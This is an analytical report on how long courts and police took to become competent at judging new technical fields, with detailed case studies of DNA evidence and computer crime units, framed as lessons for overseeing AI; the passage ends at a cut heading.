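# How quickly professions have absorbed new technical fields, and what that implies for AI oversight

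## How to date the absorption of a technical field

Professions often have to judge work from technical fields they didn't create. Judges hear evidence from geneticists, detectives examine computers, and bank supervisors inspect trading desks that mathematicians designed. At first, hardly anyone in these professions could check what the specialists said, and learning to do so took years. Courts, inspectors and regulators are now in a similar position with artificial intelligence (AI). What does this history imply for people checking AI, which changes while they study it?

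Oversight here means examining a piece of work and being able to act on what is found. Judges, safety inspectors, auditors and regulators all do this, as do the reviewers whom AI developers employ to test their own systems. Those reviewers are less independent than a regulator but usually see more. A body's oversight capacity consists of the people, tools, access and legal powers it can use to check what it oversees. A regulator with three hundred engineers still has little capacity if it has no right to enter the building.

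### Adoption, legislation and competence

People who argue about whether institutions are "keeping up" with a technology tend to confuse three events that can happen decades apart. Adoption means people use the technology. Legislation means a legislature or agency has issued rules for it. Competence means the people who must judge work from the field can tell good work from bad. For example, a police force can have a computer on every desk even if none of its detectives can tell whether a suspect altered a file.

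A rule can take effect before the people applying it are competent to do so, though the two are easy to confuse because a new rule looks like proof that somebody understood the problem. In the introduction to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a collection of essays on law and new technology, Andrew Askland argues that judges and regulators cannot apply a principle well to facts they misunderstand. One example he gives is the Daubert standard, an American test for scientific testimony under which the trial judge must decide whether an expert's method is valid. Many judges educated themselves about science because the standard gave them this duty, so anyone who dated judicial competence by the rule would have dated it too early.

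The order can also reverse, with regulators able to judge the chemistry long before the law lets them act on their judgment. In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in people or in animal tests. Toxicologists soon thought that at least half of all chemicals might cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Federal agencies tried to exempt additives with trivial risks, but the courts held them to the statute's wording, which Congress did not change until 1996.

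### The five stages

The absorption lag is the time from a profession's first use of a technical field to a stated stage of competence in judging it. The choice of stage matters a good deal. Suppose that chemists develop a test for the age of ink, and courts begin to rely on it in disputes over forged wills.

| Stage | Definition | The ink test | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First use | The profession first has to judge work that depends on the new field; the clock starts | A court accepts its first ink report | 0 |
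| 2. First serious challenge | Someone shows that the profession has been accepting what it could not check | A chemist sends one page to two laboratories and gets dates nine years apart | 3 |
| 3. Common standards | Rules or technical standards are binding, or practitioners generally follow them | Laboratories must follow a single protocol and report error rates | 11 |
| 4. Dedicated capacity | Specialist units, posts or training exist at the scale of the work | Every regional court has an ink examiner on call | 15 |
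| 5. Routine competence | Ordinary practitioners, or specialists they can readily call on, check the work reliably by a stated measure | In blind trials, examiners catch 95 of 100 planted errors | 20 |

A defender of the courts can put the lag at 3 years, the time it took for somebody to notice the trouble, while a critic who agrees on every date can put it at 20 years.

Comparisons between fields also go wrong when they mix milestones. The ink test took 11 years to reach common standards and 20 to reach routine competence. Suppose a second field reached routine competence in 16 years. Comparing that figure with the ink test's 11 makes the ink test look five years faster, though it took four years longer to reach routine competence. Changing the start date also distorts comparisons. Counting from the challenge cuts the ink test's time to common standards from 11 years to 8, and counting from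 when chemists first published the method could add a decade. This is why the start is fixed at first use. For a court, that is the day a party first relies on the new field, not the day the judge starts using new technology.

The stages do not always come in this order. A police force may set up a specialist unit before anyone agrees on standards for its work. The date of the first serious challenge depends on how hard people looked for problems. A field that goes unchallenged for ten years may have been sound, or its users may have had no opponent with the money to test it. Dating routine competence requires a measurement, such as the blind trials above. Without one, people tend to date it from when complaints died down, which is much weaker evidence.

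### The pacing problem

Writers on technology policy use the term "pacing problem" for the worry that institutions fall behind. Adam Thierer, in an essay for *The Bridge* (2018), describes it as innovation moving faster than laws and regulations can follow. He borrows the core of the idea from Larry Downes, who wrote in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally." Thierer says this happens because innovators combine components that keep getting cheaper and more powerful, the public quickly comes to expect the results, and American government has become worse at revising its own rules. He regards much of this as good news because slow regulators leave innovators room.

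The essay's evidence includes two remarks by regulators and an antitrust case, which describe different problems. An official of the US Food and Drug Administration, asked about hundreds of "rogue" stem cell clinics, said the agency could not go after all of them at once. The agency could evidently recognise a rogue clinic but had too few people to pursue them all. The US Department of Justice tried to break up Microsoft in the late 1990s, and by the time the case ended other browsers were competing with Microsoft's. That delay came from slow legal procedure, regardless of how well the judges understood browsers. Only the third example, in which the Department of Transportation wrote that driverless cars threatened to outpace its regulatory "processes and capabilities", comes close to being about competence. The essay gives all three problems the same label, but a remedy for one, such as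 hiring more inspectors, would do little for the others.

The pacing problem has also been measured only on the technology side. Gary Marchant's chapter in the collection by Marchant and colleagues documents exponential growth in computing power and biological knowledge, but for the law it offers only examples and expert opinion. In one example, a US clean air statute, Congress tied deadlines to an existing ozone standard while telling the regulator to keep revising that standard. This shows bad drafting, but it doesn't show how fast the law adapts. Peter French's foreword warns that the lag of law and ethics will grow exponentially if people let it increase, but it gives no measurements of the lag over time. Better data on the technology would not fill this gap, because a chip with twice as many transistors is not twice as hard for an auditor to check.

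Margan's *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, an article for actuaries, treats some regulatory delay as normal and reserves the term "pacing problem" for a lag that is "inordinate and unreasonable", without saying how many years that is. Margan notes that regulators sometimes wait on purpose, because early rules could stifle a young technology or because the technology may fizzle out and make the rules a waste. The time to common standards can therefore reflect deliberate waiting as well as incapacity, so a long wait for a rule is poor evidence, on its own, that nobody understood the field. Dates for dedicated capacity and routine competence help to distinguish deliberate waiting from incapacity.

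Some critics think the worry about the pacing problem starts from a mistaken picture of technology. *Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem* (2018) traces part of the worry to technological determinism, the belief that technology acts on society as an outside force. Thierer's follow-up, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), accepts a softer version in which technology drives social change but also responds to social pressure, and expects societies to "muddle through" as they have before. If a profession's choices about money, training and rules shape its lag, then a lag of 15 years reflects what that profession did under the pressures it faced, and another profession under heavier pressure might absorb a field faster.

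### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is young, people could still control it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

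People lose the power to change a technology through what Collingridge called entrenchment. Other technologies, businesses and habits come to depend on it, so changing it means changing them too. Acting late therefore raises what he called the control cost, meaning what it takes to remedy a mistaken decision. With the ink test, for example, if courts accept 50 reports a year, a flaw found in year 3 puts 150 old cases in doubt, while the same flaw found in year 20 puts 1,000 in doubt.

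The example also shows a limit of the dilemma. Collingridge was writing about steering a technology, which is a larger task than checking. A judge can throw out a bad ink report at any time without altering the course of chemistry. Delay does make it harder to undo the reliance that has built up on earlier reports.

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identify three assumptions in the dilemma, about time, knowledge and who has the power to act. They add in a note that Collingridge is "not very specific" about what "early" and "late" mean. This omission is crucial for a forecaster. The dilemma gives a reason to expect trouble if understanding arrives after entrenchment, but it does not specify whether that takes four years or forty, or whether the gap is the same in every field.

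It probably is not. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares the dilemma with some forty years of experience in managing environmental, health and safety risks. Regulators usually did start late. Millions of dirty cars, for example, were on the road before anyone began to clean them up. But control caught up often enough that the article rejects the dilemma's most extreme form, which holds that adequate control is impossible. Regulators did well when a new technology did harm in a familiar way, as when a novel factory emits a known pollutant. Control also worked in civil aviation and nuclear power, even though rare disasters are hard to analyse in advance, because a limited number of technically competent operators ran the systems and almost everyone agreed that the risks needed strict control. The hardest cases included those in which scientists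 discovered a new mechanism of harm, such as the damage that chlorofluorocarbons do to the ozone layer. The article concludes that a newly identified mechanism of harm is likely to be a better predictor of delay than a new technology.

That is the most useful refinement of Collingridge for our purposes, but it has no table of lags, and its successes are mostly good outcomes, which don't show how well the people checking safety did their jobs. An industry with a weak inspectorate can still have a fine safety record if its engineers are careful. The article concedes that a low death toll does not prove good management where disasters are rare.

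It also lists artificial intelligence with nanotechnology and synthetic biology as weakly defined technologies, where one name covers many different activities and rules can easily miss their target. Absorption is hard to date for the same reason, since "AI" has no single first use. A court that weighs the output of a face recognition program and a bank supervisor who reviews a credit model began dealing with AI in different years, and neither year is the right starting point for checking a system that writes software on its own.

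### Reference classes, base rates and unfinished cases

Collingridge left a way around the shortage of early knowledge. As Genus and Stirling point out, the knowledge that prevents big mistakes may concern a class of similar decisions, even while nobody yet knows how the technology in question will work in practice. Forecasters use the term "reference class" for the set of past cases they judge comparable enough to learn from. A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in those cases. If seven of ten past fields had common standards within twelve years of first use, the base rate for reaching that stage within twelve years is seven in ten.

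This method starts with the base rate from past fields rather than with AI itself, mostly because the details of a single case point in opposite directions, with no indication of how much each should count. AI systems change quickly, which suggests a long lag, but they may also help people do the checking, which suggests a short one. A clever person can argue for either and find the argument convincing. Starting from a base rate of, say, twelve years, that person has to state how many years each detail adds or removes, and others can dispute the number. It is fair to object that no past field may resemble AI closely enough to count, but someone who rejects every comparison still needs a starting number.

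A case is right-censored if it had not reached the stage when observation ended, so that only a minimum lag is known. Suppose a forecaster has five fields, of which three reached routine competence after 8, 11 and 14 years, and two still have not after 16 and 20 years. Dropping the unfinished pair gives an average of 11 years, which is too short because the slowest cases are the most likely to be missing. Counting them as if they had finished today gives 13.8 years, which is still only a lower bound. The median is safer, because the middle of the five lags is 14 years no matter when the last two fields reach routine competence.

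## DNA evidence in the courts

DNA typing compares DNA from a crime scene, usually from blood or semen, with DNA from a suspect. It reached American courts in 1986, when few judges or defence lawyers could tell a good test from a bad one. The public argument over DNA typing lasted for the next decade and left an unusually full record of what courts understood and when.

### What the courts had to judge

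The first widely used method relied on certain places in human DNA, called loci, where a short sequence repeats many times. In 1984 the geneticist Alec Jeffreys discovered loci where the number of repeats varies enough to help tell people apart. Each version of a locus is an allele, and everyone inherits two, one from each parent.

A laboratory cut the DNA into fragments and used an electric field to pull them through a gel, in which short fragments travelled further than long ones. A radioactive probe marked the fragments from one locus, which showed up as dark bands on X-ray film. An analyst then compared the bands from the crime scene with the suspect's. Fragment lengths varied almost continuously, and bands from the same person could shift between samples, so someone had to decide how close two bands had to be to count as a match. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Genetic Witness*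 (1990), a study for the US Congress, found that laboratories did not fully agree on how to declare a match.

A match means little until the court knows how many other people would also match. Suppose two samples share a pair of alleles at one locus, and these make up 10% and 5% of the alleles at that locus in the population. Either allele could have come from either parent, so the expected share of people with the pair is 2 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.01, or one in 100. If the samples also match at three more loci with equally common pairs, the analyst multiplies the four frequencies together, which geneticists call the product rule, and gets one in 100 million.

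The product rule assumes that having one of these alleles makes no difference to a person's chance of having the others. This assumption can fail when people mostly marry within an ethnic or religious group. In an extreme case, the population consists of two groups of equal size that never intermarry, and all eight alleles occur in only one of them. Inside that group, the alleles are twice as common as in the whole population, at 20% and 10%. As a result, 4% of the group have the pair at each locus, and about one person in 390,000 has all four pairs. Across the whole population, about one person in 780,000 has the profile, which makes it 128 times as common as the product rule predicts.

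### Acceptance without opponents

*The Science of DNA Identification* (Kaye, 2007) divides the courts' response into four phases: uncritical acceptance in the late 1980s, serious challenges from 1989, renewed acceptance in the mid-1990s, and acceptance of newer methods after that.

Judges had two main tests for deciding whether a jury could hear the evidence. Under *Frye v. United States* (1923), a new technique must be generally accepted by scientists in its field. Under the alternative, in the Federal Rules of Evidence, judges decided whether the testimony was reliable and would help the jury. The US Supreme Court tightened this second test in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), after which judges had to consider whether anyone had tested the method, whether other scientists had reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, what standards control its use, and whether it was generally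 accepted. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the choice of test made little difference for DNA, and Kaye points out that the strictness of either test depends on the judge who applies it.

Neither test helps much if only one side brings a scientist. The National Research Council's *DNA Technology in Forensic Science* (1992) reviewed the early rulings and found several hearings where this happened. The first state appeals court to consider DNA evidence, in Florida, had testimony from three prosecution experts, two of whom worked for a private testing laboratory, and none from defence experts. The court accepted that a mistake in the test would produce no result rather than a wrong one. In Virginia, a trial court that also heard no defence expert believed testimony that there was no risk of a false match, and the state's supreme court upheld the ruling.

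Having an expert did not always help. In a Texas murder case that Kaye describes, the prosecution had three professors, while the defence called a witness whose qualification was a certificate to teach life and earth sciences in public schools. He testified that radioactivity was too new for scientists to have generally accepted it, although doctors had been using it since the late 1930s.

Later courts cited rulings like these as evidence that the technique had general acceptance, and Kaye compares the result to a snowball that grows into an avalanche. By January 1990 courts in 38 states and the US military had admitted DNA evidence in at least 185 cases, and the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that police had used it in more than 2,000 investigations. Confidence in the technique was high. In February 1989 William Sessions, the director of the FBI, said, "Positive identification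 by DNA profiling is fact. It is not subjective."

The laboratories that served the police had little experience with DNA testing. In the Office's 1989 survey of 221 state and local crime laboratories, more than three-quarters called DNA typing very important to their mission, but only one did the testing itself. Nearly half had hired outside firms. The FBI had begun taking cases only in December 1988. Neither the federal government nor any state regulated DNA testing in crime laboratories or private companies. Defendants were even worse off because experts cost money. Two of the private laboratories charged between $750 and $1,000 a day for a witness.

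### *People v. Castro*

The first serious challenge to DNA evidence came in New York in 1989. Lifecodes, a commercial laboratory, had reported a match in the case against a defendant named Castro. Castro's lawyers found strong scientists to examine the laboratory's work, including Eric Lander, a mathematician turned biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The prosecution's experts included Richard Roberts, who won a Nobel Prize a few years later. The hearing lasted twelve weeks, and its record filled about 5,000 pages.

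Courts usually do not know how to proceed when scientists of this rank disagree. Here, Roberts went through Lander's objections and then proposed that the scientists from both sides meet without the lawyers. In a joint statement that Kaye quotes, they concluded that the DNA data were "not scientifically reliable enough" to show either a match or a mismatch. Lifecodes had not run experiments that might have explained some odd bands, and its figure for the probability of a chance match overstated the strength of the evidence. Judge Gerald Sheindlin excluded the match but held that the theory behind DNA typing was sound. The National Research Council committee called his hearing the first scientifically thorough one on the subject.

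*Castro* is good evidence that by 1989 outside scientists could check a laboratory's work. It is weaker evidence that judges could, because the judge in the case did not have to choose between experts who disagreed. Most courts went on admitting DNA matches afterward.

Later that year the Supreme Court of Minnesota, in *State v. Schwartz*, became the first appeals court to reject a forensic laboratory's DNA results. The laboratory had refused to reveal its population data and methods, and in a proficiency test it had wrongly attributed two of 44 samples. The sample was small, but it shows why a one-in-millions probability of a coincidental match can mislead, since the product rule used to calculate it doesn't account for laboratory mistakes. Maryland's Court of Special Appeals had admitted results from the same laboratory that year, impressed that no expert had contradicted the prosecution's.

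In Ohio, a federal magistrate in *United States v. Yee* held a thorough hearing on the FBI's methods and found the DNA evidence admissible. An Arizona judge studied the transcript of that hearing and reached the opposite conclusion. The National Research Council committee thought this might have been because he had also read a second transcript, in which four more defence experts challenged the FBI's methods.

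These comparisons suggest, but don't prove, that opposing experts did much to expose weak checking. Defence lawyers may have looked hardest for experts where the laboratory work was poorest, and a federal court in Vermont admitted DNA evidence despite a strong attack from defence experts. The arrangement also has drawbacks. Kaye notes that trials exaggerate disagreements among scientists, and he finds some of the defence objections misconceived or overblown. But he credits defence criticism with better laboratory protocols, more proficiency testing and new research on populations. The National Research Council committee wanted governments to pay routinely for defence experts.

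### The dispute over the odds

A broader attack on the product rule also began with *Castro*. Unlike a bad laboratory result, a flaw in this formula would affect every case that used it. The usual calculation treated each race as one large population that mated at random, and some prominent scientists objected that nobody had checked this assumption well enough.

Courts were poorly equipped to judge the statistics behind DNA matches. In *Caldwell v. State* (1990), a death penalty case in Georgia, a laboratory put the chance of a random match at one in 24 million. Ten experts testified, but only one, a defence witness, had examined the laboratory's population data. The state's supreme court rejected the figure but accepted another kind of calculation, wrongly believing that this one did not depend on population theory. In January 1991 the highest court in Massachusetts threw out a figure of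 one in 59 million and reversed a rape conviction, but said the prosecution might be able to support such figures by the time of a retrial.

The National Research Council's committee tried to settle the dispute in 1992 with a compromise called the ceiling principle, which Lander, a committee member, had devised. It gives the defendant the benefit of the doubt by replacing the average frequency of each allele with the highest frequency found in any of a range of population groups, subject to a minimum. In the example of the two groups that never intermarry, the analyst uses 20% and 10% instead of 10% and 5%, so the answer becomes one in 390,000 instead of one in 100 million.

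The compromise backfired in court. Under *Frye*, a judge asks whether scientists agree, and by recommending a more cautious formula the committee seemed to admit that scientists did not. *The New York Times* reported that the committee wanted courts to stop admitting DNA evidence, and its chairman had to call a press conference to deny it. Many population geneticists found the ceiling principle arbitrary and far too cautious.

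Better data and Lander's change of mind led to agreement. In 1994 Lander and Bruce Budowle, an FBI geneticist, published "DNA Fingerprinting Dispute Laid to Rest" in *Nature*, citing improved laboratory standards and new research on population subgroups. A second National Research Council committee reported in 1996 that data from groups around the world supported the usual method. Real subgroups differ much less than the two in the example. In 1997 the Supreme Court of Illinois ruled that its courts no longer needed a *Frye* hearing on the question.

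According to Kaye, Lander's public change of position and the second report impressed judges. Non-specialists can reasonably decide this way, but it depends more on trusting the right experts than on learning the science, and there were few such experts. Lander had testified against Lifecodes, advised the Office of Technology Assessment on a panel with someone from Lifecodes, devised the ceiling principle, and then co-written the article that helped to end the dispute.

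Rules for laboratories took longer. In 1990 the Office of Technology Assessment had called it imperative to set standards as early as possible. Several states had instead passed laws making DNA evidence admissible, which did not help anyone check it. In 1994 Congress passed the DNA Identification Act, which provided for an advisory board on laboratory quality, and the first national quality assurance standards followed in 1998. In *History of DNA Mixture Interpretation*, Butler (2024) thinks O.J. Simpson's 1995 murder trial helped, because the defence drew so much attention to how laboratories and police handled samples.

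### New methods and a new clock

By then laboratories were giving up the method that courts had just learned to trust. Its replacement relied on the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a small amount of DNA repeatedly until there is enough to test. The most successful version used short tandem repeats (STRs), stretches of DNA in which a sequence of a few chemical letters repeats a fairly small number of times. STRs are easier to measure than the bands used in the old method, so there was less room to argue over whether two samples matched. The FBI chose 13 standard STR loci in 1997, and by 2000 it and other laboratories had stopped using the band method.

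The National Research Council committee predicted in 1992 that later methods would give courts less trouble, since much of the theory would already have passed scrutiny. It was right about STRs, which courts accepted almost unanimously. The first commercial STR systems went on sale in 1993. Even if a court saw an STR result that same year, national standards were in place five years later, compared with twelve years for the band method. This was faster partly because the 1998 standards grew out of the dispute over the band method and covered STRs as well. The product rule and the population research also applied to STRs.

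Progress on DNA mixtures has been much slower. A stain with DNA from two people can show four alleles at a locus, and there are six ways to choose which two belong to the first person. Across 13 such loci, that person could have any of about 13 billion profiles (6 multiplied by itself 13 times). Analysts can use the strength of the signals to rule out most of these when one person left much more DNA than the other. With very little DNA, though, an allele may not appear, and the copying process may create false signals that look like alleles.

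The 1992 committee had recommended a simple method for mixtures that adds up the frequencies of every pair of alleles that would fit the pattern. This method fails if an allele is missing. British scientists had already proposed a likelihood ratio in 1991, which divides the probability of the data if the suspect contributed by their probability if someone else did. A ratio of 1,000 means that the data are 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed, not that the odds of guilt are 1,000 to one.

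The Simpson trial in 1995 was the first in which an American court heard statistical testimony about DNA mixtures. The judge refused to admit likelihood ratios, which the second committee preferred a year later. Butler reports that the judge apparently relied on the first committee's 1992 report, and that his ruling may have delayed the better method in the United States for years. So the 1992 report, which was meant to help courts, may have slowed them down on this point.

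Meanwhile, laboratories were testing smaller and smaller samples. In 2000, Britain's Forensic Science Service published a method that used 34 rounds of copying instead of the usual 28. Each round can double the DNA, so the six extra rounds can produce up to 64 times as much, but they magnify chance errors. In 2007, a judge in Northern Ireland questioned the method's reliability in a trial over the Omagh bombing, which led to a formal investigation. Laboratories increasingly turned to software that weighs the possible combinations of alleles and calculates a likelihood ratio. Between 2015 and 2018, professional bodies and the British regulator issued guidance on validating the software.

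The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology wrote in 2016 that developers of such software may evaluate their own methods, but that scientists who did not develop a method must also evaluate it before it counts as valid. Butler illustrates the point with two 1995 studies of an early PCR kit. In one, FBI scientists urged caution because the kit's signals could be uneven. The other, which the manufacturer had organised, described the balance of those signals as "a valuable asset" for analysing mixtures.

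The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reviewed the field in *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), published as a draft in 2021 and in final form in December 2024. The review reports that laboratories get the same result from a good sample of one person's DNA, whatever equipment and software they use. When laboratories are given the same mixture of DNA from more than one person, however, their results can vary widely, as several studies over two decades have found. The reviewers consider software for interpreting mixtures the best tool available, but they found that the public validation data are not detailed enough for outsiders to judge its reliability. Some laboratories invited the NIST team to inspect their data privately. The team declined, reasoning that people would then have to trust NIST instead of the laboratory.

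Proficiency tests don't show whether an analyst can interpret difficult samples, because most use DNA from one person or simple two-person mixtures with plenty of DNA. A mixture also has no single correct likelihood ratio, so nobody can mark a laboratory's number right or wrong as they could a reported match. Scientists can test software on mixtures from known contributors, but those tests only help in a particular case if the mixtures were about as complex as the evidence.

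Courts therefore did not reliably absorb later DNA methods faster than earlier ones. They accepted STR typing quickly because it gave a clearer answer to a familiar question. What they had already learned was less useful for DNA mixtures, and opposing experts often lacked the data to do what Lander had done in *Castro*.

### The stage dates

The lags for DNA from one person start in 1986, when, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, DNA evidence was first used in an American criminal proceeding. A timeline from the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the research agency of the US Justice Department, lists a civil court's acceptance of a DNA test in 1986 and the first criminal trial with DNA evidence in 1987. Starting from 1987 would shorten every lag by a year.

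The challenge clearly dates to 1989 and the standards to 1998. The date for dedicated capacity is the least certain. The FBI's 1988 unit was far too small to serve the whole country, so the better marker is 1998, when the FBI set up a national index through which federal, state and local laboratories could share DNA profiles. That date does not indicate whether defendants could get an expert.

The measure of routine competence is whether different laboratories agree on a sample from one person. They now do, but when they began to is a matter of judgment. The year 2000 is a fair estimate, because laboratories completed the change to STRs then and Kaye considers that DNA typing became a relatively mature technique in "little more than a decade". This estimate covers the specialists whom courts can call on, but not judges, whose competence nobody has measured in the same way.

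For DNA mixtures, the starting date is the Simpson trial in 1995. The challenge came by 2016 at the latest, when the president's advisers wrote about the problem, but studies had been finding disagreement between laboratories for years before that. Standards are dated from the first American guidelines on validating the software used to interpret mixtures.

| Stage | One person's DNA | Lag in years | Mixtures | Lag in years |
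|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First use | 1986 | 0 | 1995 | 0 |
| 2. First serious challenge | 1989 | 3 | 2016 at the latest | 21 at most |
| 3. Common standards | 1998 | 12 | 2015 | 20 |
| 4. Dedicated capacity | about 1998 | 12 | no firm date | unknown |
| 5. Routine competence | about 2000 | 14 | not by December 2024 | more than 29 |

The lag for DNA mixtures had not ended by the time of the NIST review, so its full length is unknown. If outsiders still cannot check the software's reliability at the end of 2026, the lag will be at least 31 years, more than twice the time that courts needed for DNA from one person.

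## Computer crime units in the police

Police officers who find a computer during a search have to deal with it straight away, whereas courts in the DNA disputes could hear from experts before deciding. If the officers handle it badly, the evidence may be lost. American police began assigning computer crime to particular detectives in the 1970s. Surveys have since counted the specialist units, so it is possible to trace how the field spread through thousands of separate organisations, but it is much harder to find out how well the units do the work.

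### What an investigator has to do

An investigator first has to seize the machine without damaging the data on it. *Electronic Evidence Recovery*, an account of the FBI's computer examiners, warns that switching a computer on or off at the wrong time can alter or destroy evidence. The examiner then copies the whole disk and works on the copy. To show later that the copy matches the original, the examiner can run both through a formula that turns the contents into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing even one letter would almost certainly change the hash.

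Investigators next have to read the disk, including any files the suspect tried to delete. On most microcomputers of the 1980s, erasing a file only changed its status in the disk's directory, and the data remained until another program wrote over it. A programmer could also mark a file as hidden, which kept its name out of the directory listing. The National Institute of Justice's *Dedicated Computer Crime Units* (1989), a study of early specialist units in American states and counties, lists several commercial programs that could recover erased files or find hidden ones. Ordinary computer owners could buy these programs, so equipment was probably a smaller obstacle than knowing what to look for.

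Finally, someone has to explain the findings in court. Prosecutors in the study said this was difficult when judges and jurors knew little about computers.

Few detectives could do any of this. The researchers found that local police often ignored the information on computers because they could not analyse it or did not expect it to be useful. One investigator said detectives had once taken years to learn the value of the notebooks they confiscated, and now had to learn the same lesson about computers. Rupert Groves, a police officer in Bedfordshire, England, recalled in Virus Bulletin's *The Thin Blue Line* (1994) that before his training he had been "completely computer illiterate" and would have floundered if a victim had reported a computer crime to him.

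Most officers do not need the full set of skills. Detective Sergeant Simon Janes, who helped run the course Groves attended, compared computer crime to a stabbing, where the detective does not have to be an expert in knife wounds but must know how to get the necessary information from the surgeon. A competent force therefore needs some specialists and many more officers who know when to call them.

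### The first units

The Los Angeles police assigned computer crime to their Major Frauds Unit in 1974. That year, a prosecutor in Alameda County, California, took on his first computer crime case. For the next decade, Los Angeles had only one or two such cases a year, and detectives handled them alongside other fraud cases. By 1985, the cases had become more frequent and complicated, and the two detectives with advanced training had retired. The department set up a separate unit that year.

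National agencies started specialist programmes at around the same time. *The History of Computer Forensics* gives 1984 as the year the FBI created its Magnetic Media Program, which later became the Computer Analysis and Response Team (CART). Packt's *Looking at the history of digital forensics* also has the FBI establishing the team in 1984, but says it did not become operational until 1991. In January 1992 Noblett, in *Computer Analysis and Response Team (CART)*, was still urging police to learn how to preserve computer evidence and to consider asking the team for help. The US Drug Enforcement Administration waited until October 1994 to start its own programme, according to the DEA's *Computer Forensics Program*. In London, the Metropolitan Police set up a computer crime unit under John Austen in 1984, by the account in iTnews' *Are Corporations Making the Internet Safe for Hackers?*

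The National Institute of Justice researchers contacted about 40 American police and prosecutors' offices and found nine units whose investigators spent most of their time on computer crime. That proportion can't be applied to offices nationwide, because the researchers looked where units were most likely to be, starting with agencies that had sent people to a federal training course and then following recommendations. They also acknowledged that other units existed. The operations were small, judging by six of the nine.

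| Unit | Began | Investigators | Outside training | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarrant County prosecutors, Texas | 1980, with an emphasis on computers from 1985 | 2 | None | 10 to 15 a year |
| Los Angeles police | 1985 | 2 | Courses on computer crime | 17 in 1988 |
| Maricopa County sheriff, Arizona | 1985 | 2 | FBI and police association courses for the senior investigator | 10 to 15 a year |
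| San Jose police, California | mid-1980s | 2 | Local seminars | 45 in fiscal 1988 |
| Baltimore County police, Maryland | 1986 | 2 | Placements with computer staff and a federal course | 41 in two years |
| Illinois State Police | 1986 | 2 | Federal course | about 25 a year |

The two Baltimore County investigators had some of the most thorough preparation. One had investigated white-collar crime for years but knew nothing about computers, and the other came from the narcotics unit and had taken up microcomputers as a hobby. They spent three months with the county's data processing staff and about two weeks at the local gas and electric company, where they learned how a large computer centre protects its systems. Elsewhere, investigators mostly learned on the job. One training expert recommended three or four days of teaching for general investigators and two to three weeks for an introductory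 technical course, but few such courses existed.

The units had little work at first, and the one in Illinois had only one true computer crime case in its first year. Reports increased after investigators gave talks to businesses, which had often preferred to fire a dishonest employee quietly. By the time of the study, every unit had more cases than it could handle. The Los Angeles unit left hardware thefts and small losses to other detectives, and police in Santa Clara County sometimes suggested that a company hire a private investigator. Counting reported crimes would have underestimated how many specialists the police needed, because some victims came forward only once there was somebody to report to.

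Baltimore County's unit arrested 35 people in two years, and all of them pleaded guilty. None of the cases went to trial, so the unit never had to defend its evidence against an opposing expert before a jury. In Alameda County, defence lawyers were only starting to become proficient in computer crime law. The early units had faced little of the kind of defence challenge that exposed weak DNA testing in *Castro*.

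Legislatures had moved much faster. Six states had computer crime laws in 1979, and 48 had them ten years later. In most of those states, a detective could charge someone with a computer crime long before the department had anyone whose main job was investigating such crimes.

### How far the units spread

The US Bureau of Justice Statistics surveys police agencies every few years. Its report *Local Police Departments 1999* (Hickman and Reaves, 2001) found that about two-fifths of the country's more than 13,000 local departments handled computer crime investigations, as did more than 90% of those serving at least 500,000 people. The response rate was high, with replies from 3,246 of the 3,319 agencies on the mailing list. But departments were asked only whether they were responsible for these investigations, so a department could answer yes without having any trained investigators.

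*The Use of Specialized Cybercrime Policing Units* (Willits and Nowacki, 2016) counts specialist units using surveys from 2000, 2003, 2007 and 2013, with 5,324 responses from 3,097 state, county and municipal agencies. The share of agencies with a unit rose from 9% in 2000 to about 27.5% in 2013, while the share that did not address cybercrime at all fell from 51% to 15.5%.

The share of agencies reporting a unit rose after 2000 but had dipped by 2013. Across all four surveys, 25% of responses reported a unit. The 2000 survey supplied 23% of all responses and the 2013 survey 47%, so the share reporting a unit in 2003 and 2007 must have averaged about 32%, higher than in 2013. Willits and Nowacki suggest that police may have cut units after the financial crisis, or that the survey may have changed. Far fewer agencies skipped the question in 2013, and some that had earlier left it blank may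 have answered no. In that case, the earlier percentages were too high.

The paper also gives the 2013 share as about half of state agencies and a quarter of county and municipal ones. The underlying figures, 48%, 26% and 23%, appear to be averages over all four surveys. Their average, weighted by the number of agencies of each type, is about 24%, which is close to the four-survey average and below the 2013 total.

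Later surveys give a much lower share of departments with specialist units, mainly because of sampling. *Exploring Cybercrime Capabilities* (Steinmetz, Schaefer and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 480 of 12,261 local departments, or 4%, had a specialist unit in the 2016 survey. The surveys include most large agencies but only a random selection of small ones. Willits and Nowacki described the agencies in their data, whereas the 4% is an estimate for every local department in the country. *Local Police Departments Personnel, 2020* (Goodison, 2022) gives separate figures for large and small departments, which combine to a national share of about 5%.

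| Survey | Agencies described | Share with a specialist unit |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | State, county and municipal agencies in the data | 9% |
| 2003 and 2007 | State, county and municipal agencies in the data | about 32% on average |
| 2013 | State, county and municipal agencies in the data | about 27.5% |
| 2016 | All local departments | 4% |
| 2020 | All local departments | about 5% |
| 2016 | Local departments serving 100,000 people or more | 46% |
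| 2020 | Local departments serving 100,000 people or more | 43% |

The low national share is less alarming than it looks because many departments are too small to need a computer crime unit. Almost half of local departments have the equivalent of fewer than ten full-time officers, and a force of six can do without a unit if it can send seized phones to a state laboratory. The figures for departments serving at least 100,000 people matter more, because these departments employ 52% of local officers despite making up only 3% of the total. The share of them with either a unit or other designated staff barely changed, from 78% in 2016 to 79% in 2020, while the share of all departments with such staff rose from 20% to about 25%.

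### Britain's national units

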